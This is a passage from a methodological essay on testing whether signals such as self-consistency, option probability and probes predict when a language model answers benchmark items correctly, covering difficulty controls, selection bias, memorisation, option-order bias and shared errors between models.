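The column for right answers is the most informative. The correlation hardly falls when only items the model got right are counted, whereas it would be near zero if a signal only separated right answers from wrong ones. So these signals respond to something that makes items hard for other models too.

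A correlation with population difficulty among a model's right answers doesn't show that a signal responds only to population difficulty, because a model can get an item right once without having mastered it. It might solve one problem 95% of the time and another 55% of the time, and get both right when tested. If the second problem is also harder for other models, a signal that perfectly tracked this model's own chance of success would still correlate with population difficulty among its right answers. The reverse happened with the HARP problem that Qwen3-8B missed. Bao and colleagues present it as a wrong answer despite perfect consistency, but the model gave the keyed answer to all seven rewordings and was wrong only on the original wording.

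Perturbation inconsistency also correlated with difficulty outside maths, at 0.24 to 0.48 across all nine combinations of three models and three tasks (MMLU, reading comprehension and logical deduction). The MMLU set had 100 items from each of six subjects, including sociology and abstract algebra, so differences between subjects may account for part of the MMLU correlations.

### Holding difficulty fixed

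To test a signal of correctness, the experimenter has to hold difficulty fixed and check whether the signal still predicts which answers are right. She can group items by how many reference models answered them incorrectly, pair each wrong answer with the right answers in the same group, and compute the stratified AUROC using these groups instead of subjects.

Comparing right and wrong answers only within a difficulty band discards most of the pairs. GPT-5.4 made 42 errors on the 200 competition problems, and 22 of them were in the hardest band, where it got only 11 problems right. Of the 6,636 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 1,142 fall within a band. For a very strong model, the method may not work at all, because nearly all its errors may be on items that every reference model fails. The reference group therefore needs to include some models about as strong as the one under test.

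Grouping items by a rough measure of difficulty also removes only part of difficulty's influence. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four in every possible way and compared the resulting difficulty rankings. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters (here, models), the seven-model measure has a reliability of roughly 0.9 on E2H-AMC and 0.6 on HARP. A signal that still predicts correctness within HARP's difficulty groups may therefore only reflect the differences in difficulty that remain within each group. Human difficulty labels aren't an adequate substitute, since they correlated with the models' failure rates at only 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC.

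Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a more refined measure. In its simplest form,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, and both are estimated together from a table of who got what right. This helps when the reference models haven't all answered the same items. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) uses it to measure how well models assess themselves. Its argument is that, without an estimate of difficulty, a gap between confidence and results could come from poor self-assessment or from a correct sense that the item is hard.

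Comparing two models on the same item avoids having to estimate difficulty, because the item is equally hard for both models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, did this with 20 models and six benchmarks. Before each model attempted an item, they asked it for a yes or no on whether it could answer. Then they checked, for each pair of models, whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no. The rank correlation was only 0.04 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.03 on a set of olympiad maths problems. The relation mostly vanished between models of equal accuracy. It remained on one maths benchmark, where the reasoning models had been solving the problem before saying whether they could.

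This is fairly strong evidence that a model's yes-or-no prediction of whether it will answer correctly reflects a sense of difficulty shared across models. It doesn't show whether the same is true of self-consistency or option probability, which are measured when the model answers the question. However, in the experiment described earlier, Kadavath and colleagues found that models predicted their own success modestly better than another model's.

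### What the question alone predicts

Another control is a question-only baseline, a classifier that uses only the text of the question, not the tested model's answers or activations, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the baseline predicts correctness as well as the signal does, the signal may add no information about correctness beyond what the question text provides.

Baselines that use only the question can be surprisingly good. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained one for each of six open models on TriviaQA, using a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. The researchers also trained probes on each tested model's activations, recorded after it read the question and before it wrote anything. The probes scored 0.73 to 0.83, and the question-only baseline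 beat the probe for five of the six models. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.64.

The probe did better on new kinds of question. Without retraining, it scored 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, against 0.66 to 0.71 for the question-only baseline. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own competence. They may be right, but the probe could also be detecting how famous the subject of a question is, which predicts success for almost any model. On questions about birth years, one model's correct answers with the highest probe scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A good check would be whether one model's probe predicts another model's successes equally well. Neither method worked on school maths problems, where no AUROC was above about 0.60.

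Crude features of a question can predict whether a model answers it correctly about as well as the model's own judgement does. Moran and Whiting counted features such as hedging words, sentences and digits. On MMLU-Pro, a classifier using these counts from the question alone predicted GPT-4o's correctness with an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4o's own judgement averaged over 20 samples. On SQuAD, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.50 and GPT-4o's judgement had 0.73. The question-only baseline therefore needs to be run on the same benchmark as the signal being evaluated.

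The comparison isn't quite fair to an unsupervised signal, because the classifier learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect. A signal that predicts correctness less well than the classifier can still be useful where no labels are available. It is more informative to put both into one regression and check whether the signal adds anything to the question-only prediction.

### Selections that distort the result

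Selecting items carelessly can distort results more than using every item, most directly when the selection is based on the signal itself. A perfectly calibrated signal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an AUROC of 0.83 over all items. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters to get a clear contrast raises the AUROC to 0.92. Dropping those quarters because their items seem too obvious to be interesting lowers it to 0.67. Accuracy is 50% in all three cases, so the selection can't be detected from the accuracy figures.

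Selecting items by the tested model's errors can be worse, because it can make a weakly useful signal look badly misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items. It always gets 700 right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 100. On each of the remaining 200, it is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. If the experimenter marks one response per item, the AUROC of self-consistency is about 0.60. To make the test harder, she then keeps only the items that the model missed in an earlier run, which are the 100 it always misses and about 60 of the uncertain ones. When she runs the model again, every right answer comes from an item with a self-consistency of 0.7, while most wrong answers come from items with a self-consistency of 1. The AUROC falls to 0.08.

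One harmless way to select items by whether the model answered them correctly is to run the model once, keep all its errors and draw a random sample of its right answers. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, so its expected value stays the same. Calibration error and the Brier score do depend on it, so they will need reweighting.

Some datasets are already selected this way. Lee chose the three handwritten texts because their style is misleading, with the youngest writer sounding the most formal. On those texts, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average stated confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a confidence of 88%. Items like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how well confidence tracks accuracy on ordinary questions.

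The last distortion is range restriction. If every item in a subset is about equally hard, there is less variation for a signal to track, and correlations shrink. When the restriction applies to one of the two variables,

r′ = r*u* / √(1 − r² + r²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation over all items, r′ is the correlation in the subset, and *u* is the subset's standard deviation on that variable divided by the full set's. Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.50 into 0.28, although the signal is as good as it ever was.

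This affects how to read one of Moran and Whiting's main results. They compared how hard items seemed, judging by the models' confidence, with how hard they actually were, and found a correlation of 0.59 on SQuAD and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. When they kept only the items on which between 10% and 90% of models were confident and between 10% and 90% were right, the correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.19. They conclude that confidence tracks performance mainly on items where all the models agree. But removing the easiest and hardest items would lower the correlations even if that conclusion were wrong. By the formula, this effect would explain the whole fall if the spread shrank to about a third of its original size on SQuAD, or about half on MMLU-Pro. I doubt that it explains the whole fall on SQuAD, but it probably explains a good part of it.

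A single narrow band of difficulty is therefore a poor controlled subset. Many narrow bands that together cover the whole range are much better, because comparisons within a band hold difficulty fixed while difficulty still varies across the subset. This variation also matters because, according to Michael and colleagues, changes in difficulty tend to affect accuracy more than confidence, so a model tested on items of one difficulty can look well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on that difficulty.

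### Which benchmarks still have enough errors

Strong models now score close to the maximum on the best-known benchmarks. The highest MMLU score on CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, is 92.4%, for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* gives a top score of 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On GPQA Diamond, LLM Reference lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon in a run by Epoch AI in October 2026. The last column below uses the method from the section on marking.

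| Benchmark | Items | Best listed score | Wrong answers left | Standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 92.4% | About 1,070 | 0.01 |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | 89.8% | About 1,220 | 0.01 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.4% | About 7 | 0.08 |

GPQA Diamond is no longer usable for testing a signal on the strongest models, though it still works for weaker ones such as GPT-4.1. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated.

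The manual check described earlier estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. At that rate, MMLU has about 900 faulty questions, and many of the 1,070 answers marked wrong may be due to errors in the benchmark.

MMLU-Pro is therefore the best of the three. The model that scored 89.8% made 1,220 errors, an average of 87 in each of the 14 subjects, which is enough for a standard error of about 0.02 within a subject. That model is older, and the newest ones probably make fewer errors, but even a model with 95% accuracy would miss 600 questions. Artificial Analysis has since dropped the test from its main set, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports. MMLU-Pro won't keep producing enough errors for long, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

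### Many models are no substitute for many items

When each model makes few errors, one option is to test many models and correlate their average signal with their accuracy. The best-known result of this kind comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers were consistent. One check was whether the probability of two events both happening equalled the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Across 14 combinations of model and prompt, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, where lower is better for both.

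Each point in that correlation represents a whole forecaster, so, like the correlations across models in the first section, it is very weak evidence about single forecasts. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are partly just better at both forecasting and consistency. They also ran ten checks on two sets of questions, and the other correlations were weaker. Agreement between forecasts for an event and its negation correlated with skill at 0.60 on questions from prediction markets and at −0.36 on questions made from news articles.

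One of their experiments bears on this more directly. They adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, which made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. If inconsistency identified bad forecasts and indicated better ones, we would expect removing it to improve accuracy somewhat.

Conversely, a signal can predict which questions a model answers correctly without predicting which models are more accurate. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of Moran and Whiting's work, reports that individual models predicted better than chance which SQuAD questions they could answer. Yet across 19 models, average confidence was almost unrelated to average accuracy.

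### Memorised items

Paleka and colleagues used only events that happened after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the outcome. Models may have memorised the answers to public multiple-choice benchmarks, because the questions and answer keys have been online for years. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* names leaked test questions as one possible reason for near-perfect scores.

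Memorised items inflate the measured relation between signal and correctness because the model answers them correctly and with high confidence. Suppose a signal has an AUROC of 0.60 on 200 unfamiliar items, of which the model answers 120 correctly. Adding 100 memorised items, all answered correctly and all with a higher signal than any unfamiliar item, raises the AUROC to (120 × 0.60 + 100)/220 = 0.78, although it is still 0.60 on the unfamiliar items.

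A correctness signal should reflect facts a model has learned, such as when Darwin was born. A problem arises when the model has instead memorised the item, for example that the answer to a particular question is C. It's hard to tell the two apart from outside the model. Pareto AI removed the passages from SQuAD so that models had to answer from memory, and noted that the models had almost certainly trained on the data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise list as a limitation that their measure of correctness isn't free of memorisation.

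Items with wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation. A model that confidently picks the ozone layer in the MMLU item described earlier was very likely trained on the key. If a model matches obviously wrong keys much more often than chance, it has probably memorised many right answers as well.

The better remedy is to include items written after the model's training cutoff and compute the AUROC on them separately. New items may be harder or easier than old ones, so the two groups should be matched on difficulty.

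### Building the subset

The order matters, because each choice should come before the experimenter has seen anything that could bias it.

1. Decide on the model, the signal and the answer to mark. Decide also whether the claim is about items within a subject or about the whole mixture.
2. Choose a benchmark on which the model makes enough errors. For an AUROC of around 0.80, about 55 wrong answers give a standard error of 0.03 and about 120 give 0.02, provided right answers are much more common. Matching on difficulty discards pairs, so plan for several times as many.
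3. Run at least seven or eight reference models from different families, some of them as strong as the tested model. Compute each item's difficulty from their answers alone, and split the models in half to see how reliable it is.
4. Check the keys of suspicious items without looking at the signal, and note which items are newer than the model's training data.
5. Draw equal numbers of items at random from each subject, across the full range of difficulty. If the tested model is strong, take more of the items that the reference models often miss, but never use the tested model's own errors to choose.
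6. Fix the list. Compute the signal on every item, and only then mark the answers.
7. Report the AUROC for the whole subset, within subjects, and within subjects and difficulty bands together, next to a question-only baseline trained on items outside the subset. If the AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.55 once difficulty is fixed, the signal was mostly measuring how hard the items are.

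## Controlling for option order and letter preference

A model that answers C to every question would always have a self-consistency of 1.0, because repeating an item never changes its answer. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four letters, its accuracy would be 25%. To control for letter preference, the experimenter can rotate the options so that each appears once in every position, and record which option the model chose instead of which letter. This model would choose a different option in each of the four rotations, so its agreement on content, the share of responses that give the most common option, would be 0.25, the lowest possible value.

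Real models have milder preferences, but these add to confidence in the same way. Suppose that on the Mars item, a weak model's knowledge alone would give probabilities of 0.40 for carbon dioxide, 0.25 for nitrogen, 0.20 for oxygen and 0.15 for argon, but the model also gives whichever option is labeled A four times its normal weight.

| Option at A | Probability of answering A | Probability of carbon dioxide |
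|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Nitrogen | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Oxygen | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Argon | 0.41 | 0.28 |

In the original order, with carbon dioxide at A, the model looks fairly confident. But it gives A the highest probability in every order, so its top answer is a different gas each time. Averaging over the four orders gives the gases probabilities of 0.37, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.17, which are close to what the model would give without its preference for A.

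A letter preference can also make a signal track accuracy when the model knows nothing about the questions. Suppose such a model answers A on half the items, with a self-consistency of 0.9, and answers B, C or D on the rest, with a self-consistency of 0.4. If each letter is the keyed answer on a quarter of the items in both halves, the AUROC is 0.50. If A is the keyed answer on 40% of them and the other letters on 20% each, the model is right on 40% of the items it answers A and 20% of the rest, and the AUROC rises to 0.62. Real answer keys can be uneven too, though usually less so. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges, and the keyed answer was A for 28.9% of them and D for 21.5%.

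### Measuring agreement on content

1. Set aside items with options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B", which change their meaning when they move.
2. Show every other item in all its rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC). This puts the keyed answer in each position once, so it balances the key without anyone having to look at it.
3. Divide the samples among the orders, for instance twelve in each of four orders instead of 48 in one.
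4. Translate each letter back into the option it stood for, and only then count.
5. Compute agreement on content over all the responses, and mark the most common option.
6. Compare pairs of responses from the same order with pairs from different orders. If order doesn't matter, both kinds of pair agree equally often.

For the model that always picks C, the agreement rate is 1 for same-order pairs and 0 for different-order pairs. For the weak model on the Mars item, the rates are 0.40 and 0.23. Pairwise agreement is better than vote shares for this comparison because the largest vote share in a small sample tends to be too high.

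A version that needs fewer responses takes one per order at temperature 0, so agreement can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested it on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 1,200 items from four benchmarks. Agreement across rotations had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80, and the top option probability from a single order did almost as well, with 0.69 and 0.78. The difference grew when the researchers stored the smaller model's weights at very low precision, which made it answer A 78% of the time. The AUROC of option probability fell to 0.56, while that of agreement only fell to 0.65. These comparisons are approximate because differences between the four benchmarks raise both signals' AUROCs, and the signals assess different answers (one from a single order, the other from all four combined).

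### What each method costs and leaves behind

| Method | Requests per item, four options | Requests per item, ten options | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | No order effect in the average |
| Rotations | 4 | 10 | Effects of which options are neighbours |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Preferences that A shares with D, or B with C |
| Letter prior from 5% of items | About 1.15 | About 1.45 | Preferences that vary between items |

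Rotations are the best default. They cancel any fixed preference for a position, but each option still comes right after the same option in three of the four orders, so the order of neighboring options can still affect the answer. Khan and colleagues combined the answers from four rotations, then reversed the options and did the same. The two combined answers differed on 19% of items for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

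A letter prior is an estimate of how much the model favours each letter regardless of which option it labels. The experimenter estimates it by permuting the options of a few items, then divides each letter's probability by the prior on the remaining items and rescales. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compares this correction with asking each question in one order and its reverse, then choosing the option with the largest product of its two probabilities. Without either correction, moving every correct answer to the same letter changed accuracy by up to 16.7 points, depending on the letter. The prior reduced this to 9.6 points and the reversal to 8.2. But the reversal reduced the number of items whose answer changed with the order by about a third, while the prior reduced it by almost nothing.

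For measuring a signal, a letter prior can correct option probabilities with little computation, but it can't replace agreement across orders. The reversal raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of items with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. Agreement among answers that a method has already combined will therefore look better than it should.

Another way to estimate a position preference is to send the model many prompts with no meaningful content and record which positions it picks (Jeong et al., 2025). This needs no extra prompts for each benchmark item, but it relies on the model having the same preference on real questions. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang et al., 2026) estimates the preference together with ability from the option probabilities of 189 models, without reordering the options. Its model of difficulty uses the answer key, so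 a signal corrected this way is no longer strictly unsupervised.

Rotating the options doesn't show whether a model prefers a letter or a position, because each letter stays in the same position. Changing the labels while keeping the order separates the two. Ovcharov did this with the questions hidden, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The model therefore avoided the first option because of its position, not its label. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) used nonsense questions and found that models differ in whether they rely on position, label or the pattern of correct answers in the prompt's examples. They suggest giving every option the same label and having the model reply with the option's full text.

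### How much agreement survives a shuffle

Ding ran a shuffle control on 48 GPQA items, twelve for each correct letter. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered each item fifty times in the original order and fifty times in each of two random orders. The majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of items for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. When Ding ran both models on 48 GPQA items in a single order, self-consistency was at least 0.8 on 63% of items for GPT-4.1 mini and 81% for GPT-4.1. Many answers that a model repeats within one order probably change when the options are reordered.

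Both models chose D too rarely, about 16% and 15% of the time, and this persisted after shuffling moved other content there, which is good evidence of a position effect. Under shuffling, Mini's accuracy fell from 50% (interval 35% to 65%) to 29% (19% to 41%), and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. A fixed preference for some letters can't explain a large fall, because the key was already balanced in the original order. Mini may have memorised some items in their published order, the letters may not have been mapped back correctly, or the fall may be chance.

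With 48 items, the 95% intervals for the stable shares are about 22% to 49% for mini and 42% to 70% for GPT-4.1. The control also has no repeat run with the original order, so some of the changes may be sampling noise. Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the confidence on GPQA is positional. I think that's right for these models, but the size of the share is very uncertain.

Stronger models seem to be less affected by option order. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for leading models such as GPT-5, and on 25% to 30% for small models. The changes went about equally in both directions.

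### Why answers flip

Ok and colleagues give the most general evidence on why answers change. They ran 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and measured each model's flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen option changes with the rotation. Across pairs of model and benchmark, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Some of this is arithmetic. Every item that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with *K* options

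flip rate ≤ *K* × (1 − accuracy).

But the relation also held where this limit had no effect. Within a benchmark, the items that flipped were mostly those where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. The gap between these probabilities separated items that flipped from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85, and it still separated them among items the model got wrong in every order.

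So a flip usually means that the model was unsure, and a letter preference then helps decide which option it picks. Ok and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. If the answer stays on one option, it lands once on every letter as the options rotate, so only flipping items can make the letter counts uneven. It follows that

unevenness over all items = flip rate × unevenness over flipping items,

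where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers. A model that flips on 60% of items with a slight lean (0.05) and one that flips on 10% with a strong lean (0.30) both score 0.03. The usual bias scores can't distinguish them, although the first model's agreement within one order is much less trustworthy. Neither factor requires the answer key.

The limit on flips also means that high accuracy hides position bias. If a model makes seven errors in each of the four rotations of GPQA Diamond, at most 28 of the 198 items can flip. Tamba makes this argument about comparisons between models in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (2026). Tamba also objects to single shuffles because they mix position bias with sampling noise and content effects. The paper offers a tool that runs each question with its options in every order.

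The evidence suggests that the bias persists in models with very low accuracy. When Khan and colleagues reduced Qwen3-0.6B's precision so far that it scored 25%, it answered A 87% of the time. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of models that check answers to questions about videos, found a drift towards early options only below a certain level of capability, although one weak model accounts for most of that result.

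### Stable answers needn't be right

The correlation of −0.95 compares different models and benchmarks, so it doesn't imply that making one model's answers more stable will make them more accurate. Hanna and Feng (2026) tested this in *A, B, C, or Stable?* with four small models on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20.3% of the MMLU questions when the options were rotated. When it first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then matched that answer to one of them, this flip rate fell to 12.6%, but accuracy stayed at 82%. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason raised its accuracy from 59% to 66%, while its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

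In the most extreme method, the model wrote an answer without seeing the options, and a program then picked the option whose text was most similar to that answer. Option order can't affect this method, so its flip rate is zero, but GPT-4.1 mini was right only 47% of the time with it.

Hanna and Feng also found that options like "all of the above" can create an apparent letter bias. Of their MMLU questions, 78 contained such an option. It was the keyed answer to 41 of them, and in 37 of those it was option D. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini saw one option at a time, without its letter, and rated how likely it was to be right. Its accuracy was 77.4% on questions keyed D and between 83.5% and 86.6% on the others. A bias against D can't explain this gap, because the model never saw the options' positions. It couldn't judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options. When those questions were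 removed, its accuracy on D rose to 82.6%.

The experimenter can drop such items, or keep the problematic option last and rotate the other three. This objection applies less to Ding's finding about D, because shuffling changed which option appeared in that position.

### Scores that combine accuracy and consistency

Some researchers build consistency into the benchmark score itself. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, make 20 altered versions of each four-option item, or 26 with five options. They shuffle the options, replace a wrong one with "none of the above", or pair the right answer with a single wrong one. Their score is

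CoRA = accuracy × [1 − (accuracy − strict accuracy)],

where accuracy is the usual score on the original items and strict accuracy counts only items that the model gets right in every version. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o scored 0.85 in the usual way and 0.73 strictly, which gives a CoRA of about 0.74. MedLlama3, a small medical model, fell from 0.74 to 0.18, for a CoRA of 0.32. Two models that looked fairly close turned out to be very different.

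CoRA counts right answers, so it isn't an unsupervised signal. Scoring whether the model picks the same option in every version, instead of whether it is right in every version, only partly fixes this, because the experimenter still needs the answer key to know which options she can remove. Only the reordered versions can be made without the key. The strict score also depends on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version would pass all ten versions of an item 60% of the time, but all 26 versions only 26% of the time.

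### Hiding the question

A model may choose the same answer in every order because one option looks right even without the question. Showing the options without the question tests for this. Ovcharov removed every exam item that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, then tested other models on the remaining 8,128. To calculate the accuracy that letter preference alone would produce, he multiplied each letter's share of a model's answers by its share of the answer key and added the products.

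| Model | Picks the keyed option with the question hidden | Expected from letter habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B beats chance only because it answers A 92% of the time and A is the most common answer in the key. GPT-5.6 uses the content of the options. For example, one item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which doesn't match the law's wording. Someone who knows the civil code could reject the wrong option without seeing the question.

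Ovcharov also moved the keyed answer through all four positions. If a model ignores content, its accuracies in the four positions must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers some positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the key at A and 65% with the key at D, but its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was using content as well as position.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Question Really Matter?* that what they call answer bias rises strongly with data contamination and depends relatively little on option position. Ovcharov found no sign of this effect in his exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those items blind.

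How well models do without seeing the question depends heavily on the format of the options. In LEXam, another set of law questions, the options are phrases like "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, and models that weren't shown the question did no better than chance.

When a model can answer from the options alone, high confidence may only mean that one option looks much more plausible than the rest. The signal can still predict right answers on that benchmark, but it may not do so on open questions, which have no options to compare. To test for this, the experimenter can run the same rotations with the question hidden, record how often the model picks the option it chose when it saw the question, and add this rate to a regression that predicts correctness from the original signal. If the signal no longer helps to predict correctness, it was mostly measuring how plausible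 the options look.

She should use the model under test for this, since GPT-5.6 could still guess half of the items left after removing the ones Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess. She also shouldn't drop items because the model answered them correctly without the question. Selecting items by the model's right answers distorts the AUROC much as selecting by its errors does.

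## Testing whether agreement reflects truth or shared error

Rotating the answer options reveals a model's preference for certain letters, but it can't reveal a mistake about the subject that the model repeats in every sample or that other models share.

### Why agreement should help, and when it can't

The argument for trusting agreement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not and make independent mistakes, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more people vote. Having several wrong options should help further, because models that err can choose different wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option items, err independently, and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. They are both right on 36% of items and give the same wrong answer on about 5%, so when they agree they are right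 87% of the time.

For any two models,

P(right | they agree) = R / (R + W × E),

where R is the share of items both get right, W is the share both get wrong, and E is how often they pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. For two models with 60% accuracy:

| How the errors fall | R | W | E | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, evenly scattered | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 87% |
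| On the same items, evenly scattered | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 82% |
| On the same items, rarely the same answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 94% |
| On the same items, usually the same answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 65% |
| On the same items, always the same answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 60% |

Missing the same items does little harm if the models give different wrong answers. Agreement loses its value when the wrong answers coincide.

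The same thing can happen with repeated samples from one model. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of samples on 60% of items, and one particular wrong answer in 90% of samples on the other 40%. Its self-consistency is 0.9 on every item, so the AUROC is 0.50, and its high-agreement answers are right 60% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help, even though they are independent, because they all come from the same distribution and only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, voting accuracy converges to the share of items on which the right answer is the most common one. Here that is 60%, while a single sample is right 54% to 58% of the time.

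If the model instead spread its samples across the options on the hard items, so that no wrong option got more than half, its most common answer would still be right 60% of the time, but the AUROC would be 1.00.

### Five ways of combining answers

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan et al., 2026) looked for a way of combining answers that reliably beats a single sample. It used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures. The questions all had two possible answers and came from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (common sense), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended.

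The researchers tried a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and a "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. If people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes but the average prediction was 92%, then "no" got more votes than predicted and the rule picks it. This is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works when an informed minority expects everyone else to be wrong.

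No rule consistently improved accuracy. On BoolQ, for example, the majority vote beat the average single sample by 5.9 points for one model and 2.2 for another, and made almost no difference for the other three. Varying the temperature changed a model's most common answer on only 2.9% of questions.

The study is weaker evidence against voting in general than its title suggests. Two-option questions have only one wrong answer, so errors can't scatter and E is always 1. In that respect they are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. The forecasting questions don't test for shared error either. Single samples were right about half the time on them, and voting can't recover knowledge that none of the voters has. Each benchmark also had at most 100 questions, which gives intervals of roughly nine points either way and could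 hide a modest gain.

Some of the Com2Sense figures are hard to believe. GPT-oss-20B's single samples averaged 62.5%, but its majority vote scored 38.9%. With two options, this gap can only occur if many votes were close, and close votes should often flip when the model answers again. Yet the most common answer changed on only 1.5% of questions between temperatures. The two accuracies may come from different prompts, or one may result from a marking error.

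The results on Humanity's Last Exam raise a different problem. The researchers kept only its 35 yes-or-no items and report an accuracy of 5.7%, which would be two right answers. Single samples from individual models were right 10% to 28% of the time, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ignorance alone doesn't put a model that far below chance, but selection could. If the makers of a benchmark keep a question only when existing models miss it, the yes-or-no questions they keep will mostly be ones where models lean toward the wrong answer. An earlier section showed that choosing items by model errors can make a useful signal look misleading, so these 35 items can't show how often consensus is wrong on ordinary expert questions.

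The same selection also explains why doing the opposite of the "surprisingly popular" rule scored 80% on these items. Reversing each model's majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead take the 80% score as evidence that the rule's signal favors wrong answers.

### Agreement about meaningless text

Their negative control is more informative. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told each model to choose A, B, C or D for each string. No choice is right, so any agreement must come from something other than knowledge of the answer.

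Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with values of Cohen's kappa up to about 0.35, and the pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1. Kappa corrects for the matches expected from how often each model uses each letter. If two models used all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they matched on 51% of strings instead of 25%.

This rules out shared factual knowledge as the only source of agreement between models. A shared preference for one letter can't explain the agreement either, because kappa already corrects for it. The models must be responding to the strings themselves in similar ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to biases that the models share from training. A simpler possibility is that models copy a letter they see, since about three quarters of such strings contain a capital A, B, C or D. Leaving those letters out of the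 strings would test this.

The control doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same cause. Cues that affect a model's answers when it has no relevant knowledge may have no effect when it does. The control still takes little compute, so experimenters can run it on their own models. A pair of models with a high kappa on the control is a poor choice for checking each other's answers.

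### Do two models pick the same wrong option?

A more direct test uses only items that two models both get wrong. Ding ran this test across providers, comparing GPT-4.1's majority answers on 46 GPQA questions with those of three Claude models.

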